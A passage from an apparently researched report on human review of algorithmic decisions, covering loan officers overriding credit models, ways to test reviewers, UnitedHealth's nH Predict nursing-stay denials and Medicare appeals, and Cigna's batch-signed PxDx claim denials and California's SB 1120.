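Officers added more when their notes recorded facts such as family support for the borrower or an explanation for a lawsuit. Each sign of such information was associated with a gain of roughly 0.2 to 0.45 percentage points. They added less when they shared a hometown with the borrower or had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. They also added less at peak hours and around national holidays, which the researchers treat as signs of mental fatigue. The largest loss associated with fatigue or algorithm aversion was about 1.4 percentage points.

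In July 2024, the company began to judge officers explicitly on the quality of their loans. Personal ties and pressure to approve then did less damage, and the officers' extra information became more valuable, but fatigue and algorithm aversion did more damage. Because the study covers only approved loans, it leaves out good borrowers whom officers refused against the model's recommendation.

Other field experiments suggest that reviewers need to know when to disagree. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) studied loan evaluators who worked with an accurate algorithm. Only some evaluators could see the main factors behind its recommendations. Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that seeing the factors hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed but made their overrides more effective. They could spot cases where the reasons for a recommendation seemed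 inconsistent. People and algorithm together wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones, but evaluators made decisions worse when they disagreed too often.

In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) ran a related experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators did better when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. Those explanations have to be right, because a method that names the wrong factors in a letter to an applicant will also mislead a reviewer.

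### Averages across many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments from many fields. Combinations of people and AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with Hedges' *g* = −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average results divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Combining people and AI improved results when people alone were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) note in *Humanwashing* that the losses occurred in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains.

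Simple arithmetic helps explain why good software is hard to improve on. Suppose the software gets 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong and all errors are equally serious. Each override either removes an error or adds one, so a reviewer helps only if more than half of the overrides are correct. Random overrides would be correct 10% of the time, so the reviewer has to be right more than five times as often as chance. If the software gets only 20 decisions wrong, the reviewer has to be right more than 25 times as often as chance.

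Overrides do not need to be correct as often when they address the more harmful kind of error. If a wrong denial does three times as much harm as a wrong approval, changing denials to approvals reduces total harm as long as more than a quarter of those changes are correct. Reviewing denials can therefore be justified even if it slightly lowers overall accuracy.

### What may change with language models

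The lending studies mostly concern older kinds of software. The car lender used a regression, the trade credit platform used a neural network trained on payment records, and the Joint Research Centre used random forests, which combine many decision trees.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI by itself. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the researchers warn that this association may not be causal.

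AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. Results varied widely between experiments, which used a mix of measures such as speed, accuracy and creative quality. A bank therefore can't use the averages to predict what will happen when its credit officers review loan memos.

The suppliers' advantage in the slider experiment seems the most likely to shrink. They had information that the model didn't, but a language model can now read emails, call transcripts and a salesperson's notes. In 2018 the neural network already matched the suppliers on private firms with social media accounts. People would keep an advantage only where nobody has written the information down, or where someone has to ask for it.

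The low rate at which the Joint Research Centre's professionals followed advice may also not hold when the advice is a memo. The professionals saw plus and minus signs beside a handful of traits. A well-written memo recommending refusal may be more persuasive, and it also determines which facts the reviewer reads first.

However, language models make some mistakes that are easier for people to catch. A reviewer can notice that the memo gives an income of $6,400 and the payslip $4,600 without special insight into the borrower. We can learn little about this kind of checking from the car loan results, because the machine's advantage there was in estimating risk from facts already on file.

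### Green's objection

In 2022, Ben Green published a critique of policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Wilson and colleagues quote him as saying that these policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can do this effectively. Green argues that people cannot, and that the policies therefore do harm. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm because a person will check it, then avoid responsibility when the check fails. According to Kandikatla and Radeljić, Green proposes relying mainly on institutional oversight instead.

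Kandikatla and Radeljić also relay a warning that people in the loop can become scapegoats for failures that began in opaque software. A loan officer who signs a refusal is easier to blame than a model, even if the officer could not realistically have caught the error.

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at a large European savings bank. Some customers received investment advice from an AI alone, while others received advice on which a banker had the final say. The bankers did not lower the quality of the advice, and their customers were more likely to follow it, especially on riskier decisions, and ended up better off. But customers who trust advice more because a banker approved it may also be more likely to follow bad advice when the banker has missed the problem.

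Green wrote about governments. Unlike a government, a bank loses money when a reviewer approves bad loans, so it has its own reason to check that reviewers do their job. It has much less reason to check for wrongful refusals, which it seldom discovers. Green's objection is therefore strongest for denials, the decisions for which people most often propose human review.

### When oversight can work

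The reply to Green is that people can oversee software if they have the information, authority, time, motivation and feedback to do so. The lending studies support this, though none tested all five conditions together.

The best-supported explanation is that human reviewers improve decisions when they have information the model lacks. The suppliers and the Chinese loan officers improved on a model when they had such information, while the Joint Research Centre's professionals, who had none, did no better by using their own judgment.

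An override button alone does not give reviewers authority over a decision. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Lu recommends that banks define who makes the final decision and when that person may depart from the algorithm.

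Reviewers need time to look beyond the recommendation. The Chinese officers had about half an hour with each applicant and still did worse when they were busy. Someone who signs off medical claims in batches does not have comparable time to examine each one.

Motivation can make decisions worse, as it did when car underwriters wanted to win auctions. The Chinese company's new performance policy reduced that problem but seems to have made officers more likely to distrust the model or get tired. A lender that punishes staff for every default can also expect them to reject more applicants.

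Feedback tells reviewers whether they were right to disagree with the AI. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they had none. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recommend giving reviewers data on their own performance and biases, letting them justify overrides, and monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions.

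This reply refutes the claim that people can never oversee an algorithm. It doesn't justify a law or company policy that merely requires a human reviewer, because such a rule can be satisfied without meeting any of the five conditions. Anyone who relies on the reviewer as a safeguard should have to show that the reviewer catches mistakes.

### How to test a reviewer

One way for a manager to test reviewers is to add files with known mistakes, such as another person's unpaid bill or a misread salary, to the normal queue and count how many the reviewer catches. The files must be fictitious, or the manager must correct them before any decision takes effect. The queue must also contain sound recommendations, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

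A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch errors. If a reviewer catches 12 of 40 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 45%. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who catches a misplaced decimal point may not question a plausible but wrong account of a borrower's debts.

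A blind second review tests whether the software's recommendation sways loan officers. A second officer decides the same case without seeing the recommendation or the first officer's decision. Suppose officers who see a recommendation to refuse agree with it in 95% of cases, while blind reviewers refuse only 70% of the same applicants. Then the recommendation is probably changing many decisions, but the gap isn't evidence of which officers are right. Agreement between the two officers doesn't prove accuracy either, since they may share a prejudice.

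Lenders can count overrides most easily, but the override rate is the hardest measure to interpret. Return to the lender whose staff confirm 99% of the software's recommendations. Here are three ways in which they could override 100 out of 10,000:

| | Good software, careful reviewers | Poor software, passive reviewers | Poor software, bad overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
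| Wrong recommendations overridden | 90 | 100 | 20 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong final decisions | 20 | 900 | 1,060 |

In the last column, the reviewers make the decisions worse. A low override rate therefore does not prove that the model is good or that the reviewer is passive. Planted errors would help to tell these cases apart, because the reviewers catch 90%, 10% and 2% of the wrong recommendations. A high override rate is equally ambiguous, as the Joint Research Centre's experiment showed.

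Lenders can also judge overrides by how the loans turn out, provided they compare the default rate with the break-even rate and not just with the rate on their other loans. Suppose reviewers approve 200 people whom the software would have refused, and 16 of them default. That is a default rate of 8%, compared with 4% on the lender's other loans. If each repaid loan earns $600 and each default costs $5,400, the lender breaks even at a default rate of 10%. The 184 repaid loans earn $110,400 and the 16 defaults lose $86,400, so the overrides make $24,000. With only 200 loans, that profit could still be due to luck, because the confidence interval for the default rate runs from about 5% to 13%, which includes the break-even rate.

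When a reviewer refuses an applicant the software would have approved, the lender cannot find out whether that person would have repaid unless it approves a few such applicants at random. Alternatively, the lender could let the software decide a random share of the cases that normally go to reviewers, and compare the results with those of human review. This directly measures what the reviewers add, but only if the lender counts the good customers who were refused as well as the loans that went bad.

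Loan outcomes take a long time to appear. In the car loan data of Jansen and colleagues, the risk of default peaked about two years after the loan began. A tired or careless reviewer may decide thousands more cases in that time. Lenders could detect the problem within weeks by planting errors in some cases and checking whether the reviewer catches them.

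## nH Predict: predicted nursing stays and Medicare appeals

nH Predict is a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a skilled nursing facility, where nurses and therapists help people recover from a fall, a stroke or an operation. A company called naviHealth uses it to manage this care for insurers. UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. Patients and their families say that UnitedHealth used the program's estimates to decide when to stop paying. UnitedHealth answers that a doctor decides every denial. Both could be true, because a doctor may make the final decision on a case that only reached her because the predicted stay was running out.

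The government pays Medicare Advantage insurers a set amount for each member, so an insurer keeps more money when a member's stay in a skilled nursing facility is short or never happens. Traditional Medicare, the government-run alternative, paid an average of $16,000 per stay in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

### From a prediction to the last paid day

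According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (2026), by the insurance industry critic Potter, nH Predict compares each new patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care they should need. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a patient who entered a nursing facility on 3 June 2019. A naviHealth document projected 16.6 days of care from the experience of "similar patients", and the patient's lawyer said that naviHealth issued a denial on day 17. The reported timing closely matches the projection, but one case can't show how often this happened.

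In a court filing, *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group describes how its staff divide the work. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, follows the patient's progress and may approve more care but not deny it. If the coordinator can't establish that the care is medically necessary, a medical director, who is a physician, reviews the patient's clinical information and decides. If the medical director denies the care, the patient receives a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, which gives the last day the insurer will pay for.

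In this process, the coordinator chooses when to refer a case, and one who treats the predicted day as a deadline will refer patients as that day approaches. The prediction could then largely determine the date in the notice, even though the software doesn't deny anything and a doctor approved the date.

### What reporters, patients and UnitedHealth say

The evidence for such a deadline comes from internal naviHealth documents that the news outlet STAT reported on in 2023. They set coordinators a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, which is about four hours for a 17-day prediction. Potter writes that staff who missed the target risked discipline. If naviHealth applied the target to a coordinator's average, a long stay could offset a short one, but a coordinator with several patients who recovered slowly would still be under pressure to end someone's stay early.

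In the lawsuit *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors. They also allege that the company knew that only about 0.2% of patients appealed the resulting denials and that about 90% of those appeals succeeded. Lokken was a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealthcare (UnitedHealth's insurance arm) paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

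UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions and calls it a "care support tool" that helps patients and staff plan for future needs. According to UnitedHealth Group, naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, 1,500 of whom work on continuing stays, and about 122 medical directors, who train for eight to twelve weeks when they join. The company also defends reviewing whether care is necessary, pointing out that Congress wanted private Medicare plans to control costs.

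UnitedHealth and the reporters also disagree about whether the program influenced who could enter a nursing facility. A naviHealth presentation from January 2022 describes a coordinator completing nH Predict while the patient is still in hospital, "to determine optimal" placement. UnitedHealthcare told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the presentation was wrong if it suggested that the algorithm decided admissions.

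The company's account establishes who had the authority to deny care, but not how they used it. It would help to know how often medical directors approved more days for patients referred by coordinators, and how often they did so after the predicted day had passed. A doctor who sometimes keeps a patient in care against the prediction is exercising judgment, but doctors who almost never do so may be making the automatic decision that coordinators are not allowed to make.

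### The lawsuits so far

Lokken's estate and the other plaintiffs sued in November 2023 and hope to represent everyone whose benefits UnitedHealth denied because of nH Predict. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of their seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The dismissed claims included unjust enrichment and insurance bad faith, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*.

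The two surviving claims are for breach of contract and breach of the related duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's coverage documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the judge allowed the plaintiffs to argue that the company broke this promise. The case is therefore mainly about who made the decisions, and the plaintiffs could win or lose regardless of how accurate the predictions were.

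On 9 March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also hand over documents from its AI Review Board about the board's oversight of the program, and those showing the savings it expected on care after hospital stays when it bought naviHealth. Finally, it must produce documents on the performance evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors going back to November 2017. These could confirm or refute the reported 1% target.

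UnitedHealth does not have to disclose nH Predict's data, rules or source code, or the medical guidelines behind it, because the court was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. The plaintiffs may therefore learn whether staff had to follow the predictions but be unable to test those predictions. The court did not decide whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

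By August 2026 neither side had taken sworn testimony, and the plaintiffs had not yet argued that the case should proceed as a class action, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026). UnitedHealth said the plaintiffs had a new theory, that the company obtained inflated Medicare rates through misstatements to the government. It asked to add the defence that people can't use such lawsuits to challenge rates a regulator has approved. In Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs replied that the request came more than a year too late.

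Humana, the second-largest Medicare Advantage insurer, also used naviHealth and faces a class action on nearly identical facts, according to Potter. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, reports that senators wrote to Humana in 2026 to ask whether its policy still forbade software from making final denials.

### The Senate's figures

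The Senate staff obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. The three companies also supplied figures on prior authorisation for 2019 to 2022. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate hardly changed overall but rose sharply for care after hospital:

| UnitedHealthcare requests | Denied in 2019 | Denied in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All types of care | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| Care after hospital | 8.7% | 22.7% |
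| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay was 10.9% in 2020 and 16.3% in 2021. naviHealth had provided some services to its plans since July 2019, but 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed requests for nursing facilities. CVS and Humana also denied care after a hospital stay more often than care in general. In 2022, the denial rate for this care was about three times as high at CVS and more than 16 times as high at Humana.

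The figures are strong evidence that UnitedHealthcare became much stricter about post-hospital care, but weak evidence that nH Predict was the reason. When naviHealth took over the requests, it brought its own staff and procedures as well as its software. The pandemic also complicates the comparison, because insurers could temporarily pause prior authorisation during the emergency (KFF, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, 2026). The Senate staff called the data troubling whether the denials came from predictive technology or from human discretion.

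The nursing facility figures count denied admissions, whereas Lokken's insurer stopped paying for a stay that had already begun. If coordinators ended every stay on the predicted day, the denial rate for admissions might not change. Insurers do not have to report in full how many notices ending payment they issue or how many patients appeal, so the senators asked them for these numbers in their 2026 letters.

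The Senate documents give more direct evidence about a different program, a model UnitedHealthcare tested in early 2021 that approved some requests automatically and set others aside for staff. Reviews became faster and denials increased. According to the company's minutes, the extra denials came from evidence against approval that the original review had missed. If so, the model may have corrected mistaken approvals. The Senate staff noted that clinicians still made the denials but issued more of them when they used the technology. This supports the concern that software that can only approve requests can still affect how people handle the rest.

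The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations documented a December 2022 discussion in a UnitedHealthcare working group about using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such a model to withdraw bad denials before they hurt anyone, or to deny care to patients who were unlikely to appeal. The subcommittee did not document either use.

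### What Medicare requires

Under the Medicare statute, coverage for a stay in a skilled nursing facility depends on whether "the individual needs" daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation that, in practice, only such a facility can provide. The test does not mention how long similar patients stayed.

Since 2024, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage insurers to follow the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare. They may use prior authorisation only to confirm a diagnosis or check that care is medically necessary, as KFF explains. When deciding whether care is necessary, they must consider the patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes.

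The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, applied these requirements to algorithms in a memo to insurers on 6 February 2024. An insurer may use software to help predict how long a patient will stay, but it may not stop paying based on the prediction alone. Before sending the notice, it must reassess the patient and find that they no longer qualify for that level of care. An algorithm that determines coverage from a large dataset instead of the patient's own records does not comply.

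This guidance came too late for Lokken, who was in rehabilitation in 2022. An insurer breaks the rule if it ends payment based only on the prediction, but the rule doesn't define how much influence a prediction may have on the doctor who reassesses the patient. European courts have faced the same difficulty with credit scores. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommended stronger rules to prevent software from having undue influence, because nurses and doctors may feel pressure to approve whatever the software recommends.

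### Why an average can't settle one patient's need

Suppose ten earlier patients resembled a new one in age, diagnosis and ability to walk, and each stayed exactly as long as they needed. Their stays lasted 7, 9, 10, 12, 13, 14, 16, 20, 27 and 38 days, an average of 16.6 days, the same as in the naviHealth document. If an insurer had stopped paying for all of them after day 17, three would have lost a total of 34 days of necessary care.

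The average is also most misleading on the day the insurer would use it. By the end of day 17, the seven patients who recovered faster have gone home. The three who remain need an average of about 28 days in total, so a patient who still needs care at that point should expect to stay about 11 more. The original estimate included the patients who have already left, so it is a poor guide for someone whose recovery is known to be slow.

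A better model could narrow the range by using more detail about each patient, or update its estimate every day, but it would still be predicting when the need for care will probably end. A nurse or therapist at the bedside can check whether that need has ended, for instance by seeing whether the patient can get out of bed safely.

The earlier stays may not show how much care patients needed. If some patients left because their insurers stopped paying, the average partly reflects old payment decisions. If staff must keep new stays close to the predictions, the new stays will make the predictions look accurate. An outsider would need the program's data to find out how serious these problems are. Lenders face a related problem when they learn only from applicants they approved.

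The prediction can still be useful. A facility that expects a patient to leave in about two weeks can order a walking frame and book a home nurse in advance. A stay that runs far beyond the estimate may also justify examining the patient again, as long as the examination decides the outcome.

### How a patient appeals

The route depends on what the insurer has refused. A patient whose insurer refuses admission to a nursing facility has up to five levels of appeal:

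| Level | Who decides | When the patient must ask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The insurer, using someone who did not make the first decision | Within 65 days of the notice |
| 2 | An independent reviewer under contract to Medicare | No request needed if the insurer upholds its denial |
| 3 | An administrative law judge | Within 60 days of the previous decision |
| 4 | The Medicare Appeals Council | Within 60 days |
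| 5 | A federal district court | Within 60 days |

At each of the first two levels, the reviewer has 30 days to decide a standard request for care, or 72 hours if waiting could seriously harm the patient. The judge and the court hear only cases in which the disputed amount meets a minimum, which is much higher for the court.

A patient already in a facility gets a faster appeal but has much less time to file it. The notice must arrive at least two days before payment ends, and the patient must appeal by noon on the day before it ends. The appeal goes to a quality improvement organisation, an outside body whose doctors review care for Medicare. It normally decides by the end of the day after it receives the records it needs. The insurer must prove that payment should end. If the patient loses, she can ask the same organisation to reconsider and then go to a judge.

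Payment still stops on the date in the notice unless the reviewer rules for the patient. A patient recovering from a broken leg may have a day to decide whether to appeal, and if she stays and loses, she may have to pay for the days after that date.

### The newest figures

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services studied admissions that 19 insurers refused in June 2024. These insurers cover about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026). HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) reports that the insurers denied 12% of requests for skilled nursing facilities, with rates at individual insurers ranging from 0.4% to 23%. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

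naviHealth handled half of all the requests. It denied 14%, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. On appeal, insurers reversed 97% of its denials. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its own appealed denials, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

Results were very different for other kinds of care after a hospital stay. KFF reports that insurers denied 54% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation hospitals, which provide more intensive therapy, and reversed 43% of the denials that patients appealed. The share reversed ranged from 14% to 86% across insurers, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA). For all types of care in 2024, KFF counts 4.1 million denials, or 7.7% of requests. Patients appealed 11.5% of these denials, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in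 part.

### What an overturn rate can't show

Out of 100 denials, patients appeal 12, and the insurer reverses 80% of those, or 9.6 on average. It upholds the other 2.4, and nobody reviews the remaining 88. If every reversal marks an error and every upheld denial was right, at least 9.6% of the denials were wrong. If all 88 unreviewed denials were wrong too, the figure rises to 97.6%. The 80% overturn rate can't narrow this range, because people who appeal may differ from those who don't. For instance, they may have more determined doctors or relatives with time to make phone calls.

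The lawsuit's best-known number, 90%, is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, though people often quote it as nH Predict's error rate. If patients appealed 0.2% of denials, as the plaintiffs claim, and won 90% of those appeals, the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. The inspector general's much higher appeal rate of 18% is for refused admissions, so it does not show whether the plaintiffs' 0.2% is right.

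Even the lower limit is uncertain, because a reversal does not always mean the first decision was a mistake. Suppose a hospital requests a nursing facility stay but leaves out the therapist's assessment. Nothing in the file shows that the patient needs daily help, so the insurer refuses. On appeal, her doctor sends the assessment and the insurer approves the stay. The first reviewer judged the file correctly, even though the patient needed the care. Incomplete records are common in this kind of care. In traditional Medicare, insufficient documentation accounted for 75.5% of improper payments for skilled nursing facility stays, according to CMS's *Skilled Nursing Facility Services*.

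Missing documents don't always excuse the insurer, however. In an earlier study, the inspector general's experts reviewed denials and found that unnecessary requests for documents were one of the main causes of wrong decisions, according to the physical therapists' association APTA (2022). In April 2022, naviHealth told employees who took calls from hospitals and doctors not to help the callers answer the questions it used to collect information for these decisions, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

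Insurers may also reverse a sound denial because defending it isn't worth the risk. If an insurer upholds its decision, the case goes to the independent reviewer, and a loss there lowers the plan's public quality rating. KFF suggests this as a possible reason for the 95% overturn rate. UnitedHealth's 99.7% rate could mean that nearly every patient who appealed had a good case, or that the company reverses almost any denial that is appealed. Either would be bad for patients who don't appeal. In the second case, two people with identical needs can get different care because only one of them appealed.

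Having experts review denials whether or not patients appealed gives a much better estimate of how many were wrong. The inspector general's earlier study did this and found that 13% of prior authorisation denials were mistaken, according to APTA. The problems were especially pronounced for a few kinds of care, including stays after hospital, but the 13% figure covers many kinds and does not measure nH Predict's errors. To measure those, experts would have to review a random sample of cases in which payment ended near the predicted day, including patients who went home without complaint.

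### Review before or after the denial

Reviewing denials only on appeal keeps the caseload small because most people don't appeal. Independent review of every denial would have added about 3.6 million cases in 2024. But when review depends on an appeal, some patients go without care they need while they wait, and others never get it. Initial denials delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average, according to KFF, and many patients pay a daily charge for the extra time in hospital.

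Suppose an insurer plans to stop paying for 100 nursing stays, and 13 of the patients still need care. If 12% of patients appeal, and those wrongly denied are no more likely to appeal than the others, only one or two of the 13 will reach an independent reviewer. Suppose instead that an outside clinician checks all 100 cases first. Each check takes a day and costs $100, and the insurer pays $500 for the patient's extra day in the facility, for a total of $60,000. Preventing each wrong denial then costs about $4,600 if the clinician catches all 13, or about $9,200 if she catches only half.

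Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to the patients and whether the insurer's own medical directors already catch most mistakes. Some patients might manage at home with a visiting nurse, while others might fall and return to hospital. UnitedHealth can fairly say that a doctor reviews its cases before any denial. An additional review is useful only if the clinician has the patient's current records and the authority to extend the stay. She should also reach her own view before seeing the prediction, to reduce the risk of automation bias.

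Refused admissions are harder, because a patient waiting in hospital loses time during the review too. The insurer could approve the first few days in the nursing facility and review the case there. It would then pay for some unnecessary days, but a slow review would cost it money instead of delaying the patient's recovery.

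## Cigna's PxDx: denials signed in batches and the laws on human review

UnitedHealth says one of its doctors reads a patient's clinical information before the company stops paying for a nursing stay. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported, in an investigation with The Capitol Forum, that doctors at Cigna, another large US health insurer, had denied claims without opening the patient's file. It cited internal documents and former employees. Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", and disputes ProPublica's description of it.

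### How PxDx worked

A doctor's claim to an insurer carries one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. Cigna's staff drew up a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses that qualified each one for payment. Software compared the codes on each claim with this list. If they matched, Cigna could pay automatically. If they didn't, the software marked the claim for denial and passed it to a medical director.

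The medical directors then signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A full-time doctor works about 330 hours in two months, so one doctor could have signed them all in less than a third of that time. If the doctors had spent five minutes on each claim, they would have needed about 25,000 hours, the work of about 76 full-time doctors.

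Cigna adopted PxDx because manual review was expensive. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led its development, told ProPublica that reviewing a small claim could cost more than paying it. Before PxDx, an ordinary denial went through a nurse and a medical director and could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna paid many small bills instead of reviewing them.

In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as heart rate and sweating. In an internal presentation, its staff estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. At $200 per claim, a doctor's review would have cost more than it saved. That expense had protected patients with small bills until Cigna added the test to the list.

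Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor with persistent bone pain, appealed one after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna said the test was not "medically necessary". A different Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer ruled for him seven months after the test. The doctor who upheld the denial had apparently consulted the records, so in this case reading them was not enough to correct the mistake.

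### Cigna's defence

Cigna told ProPublica that it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so no patient lost care. In its request to dismiss a lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna (2024) described the process as a way to check whether a member's plan covered certain treatments. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". It admitted that it used the process for high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments, and that it used it to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

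Comparing two codes with a list is simple. It involves no prediction, and anyone with the list could see why a claim failed. That is enough for some denials, such as when a plan excludes a treatment for everyone, because there is nothing for a doctor to judge. Medicare also blocks wrongly coded claims automatically, though ProPublica notes that Medicare does not use that system to reject claims on medical grounds.

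Medical necessity is different because it depends on the patient. Two people can have the same diagnosis code even though only one has the symptoms that justify a test. Former Cigna doctors complained that the claims routed for denial lacked even basic facts such as the patient's race and gender. The tool's simplicity therefore counts against Cigna, because the doctor has to add more when the software uses less information.

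The 300,000 figure doesn't show how many denials were wrong. Some of the tests may have been useless, and Muney said the system was meant to stop unnecessary or harmful care.

### *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. They alleged that their plans promised a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna replied that it had kept the promise, because its medical directors used PxDx to make the denials.

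Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that Cigna could not reasonably read the promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also accepted that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot oversee the software.

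At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the order explains what the promise would mean if the patients' account is right, but doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. The judge let some of the plaintiffs continue with claims that Cigna breached its fiduciary duty to act in the interests of plan members and that it broke California's unfair competition law. He dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified plan terms that covered their treatments, but he allowed them to amend it.

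Suzanne Kisting-Leung, the first-named plaintiff, lost on all three claims. Cigna produced evidence that it hadn't used PxDx for her ultrasound scans and had denied payment because her plan didn't cover them. The plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary. Two other plaintiffs had the same problem. Patients see only the letter and the bill, so they can easily be wrong about which process led to the denial.

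By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, one with a denied vitamin D test and one with denied spinal injections, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed giving the plaintiffs until 29 October to ask to represent a wider class of patients, with written arguments on the request running until March 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit in Connecticut, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, shares much of the evidence and many of the witnesses.

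### A signature without a review

A doctor can sign a denial, and so take responsibility for it, without considering the evidence. According to the former employees, no PxDx denial took effect until a doctor approved it, so every denial had a human in the loop. If their account is right, this human involvement still wasn't meaningful, because the doctors lacked the information and time to reach a different result.

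The average of 1.2 seconds makes this obvious, but most cases would be less clear. If Cigna had required its doctors to keep each file open for a minute, they could have waited and signed anyway. Better evidence would be a record of which documents the doctor opened, a reason that refers to the patient's own condition, and some recommendations that she rejected. An insurer could also test its doctors, as a lender can test loan officers, by planting claims whose codes are mismatched but whose medical records plainly justify the treatment.

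### California's SB 1120

Even before SB 1120 took effect in January 2025, California allowed only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny or modify a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. The plaintiffs rely on that older rule. SB 1120 added requirements for software to the same part of the state's health code and matching provisions for insurers to the insurance code.

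The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" that a health plan or its contractor uses to review whether care is necessary. It applies to reviews before, during and after treatment. Cigna therefore could not avoid the law by showing that PxDx is too simple to be AI, or that patients had already had their tests.

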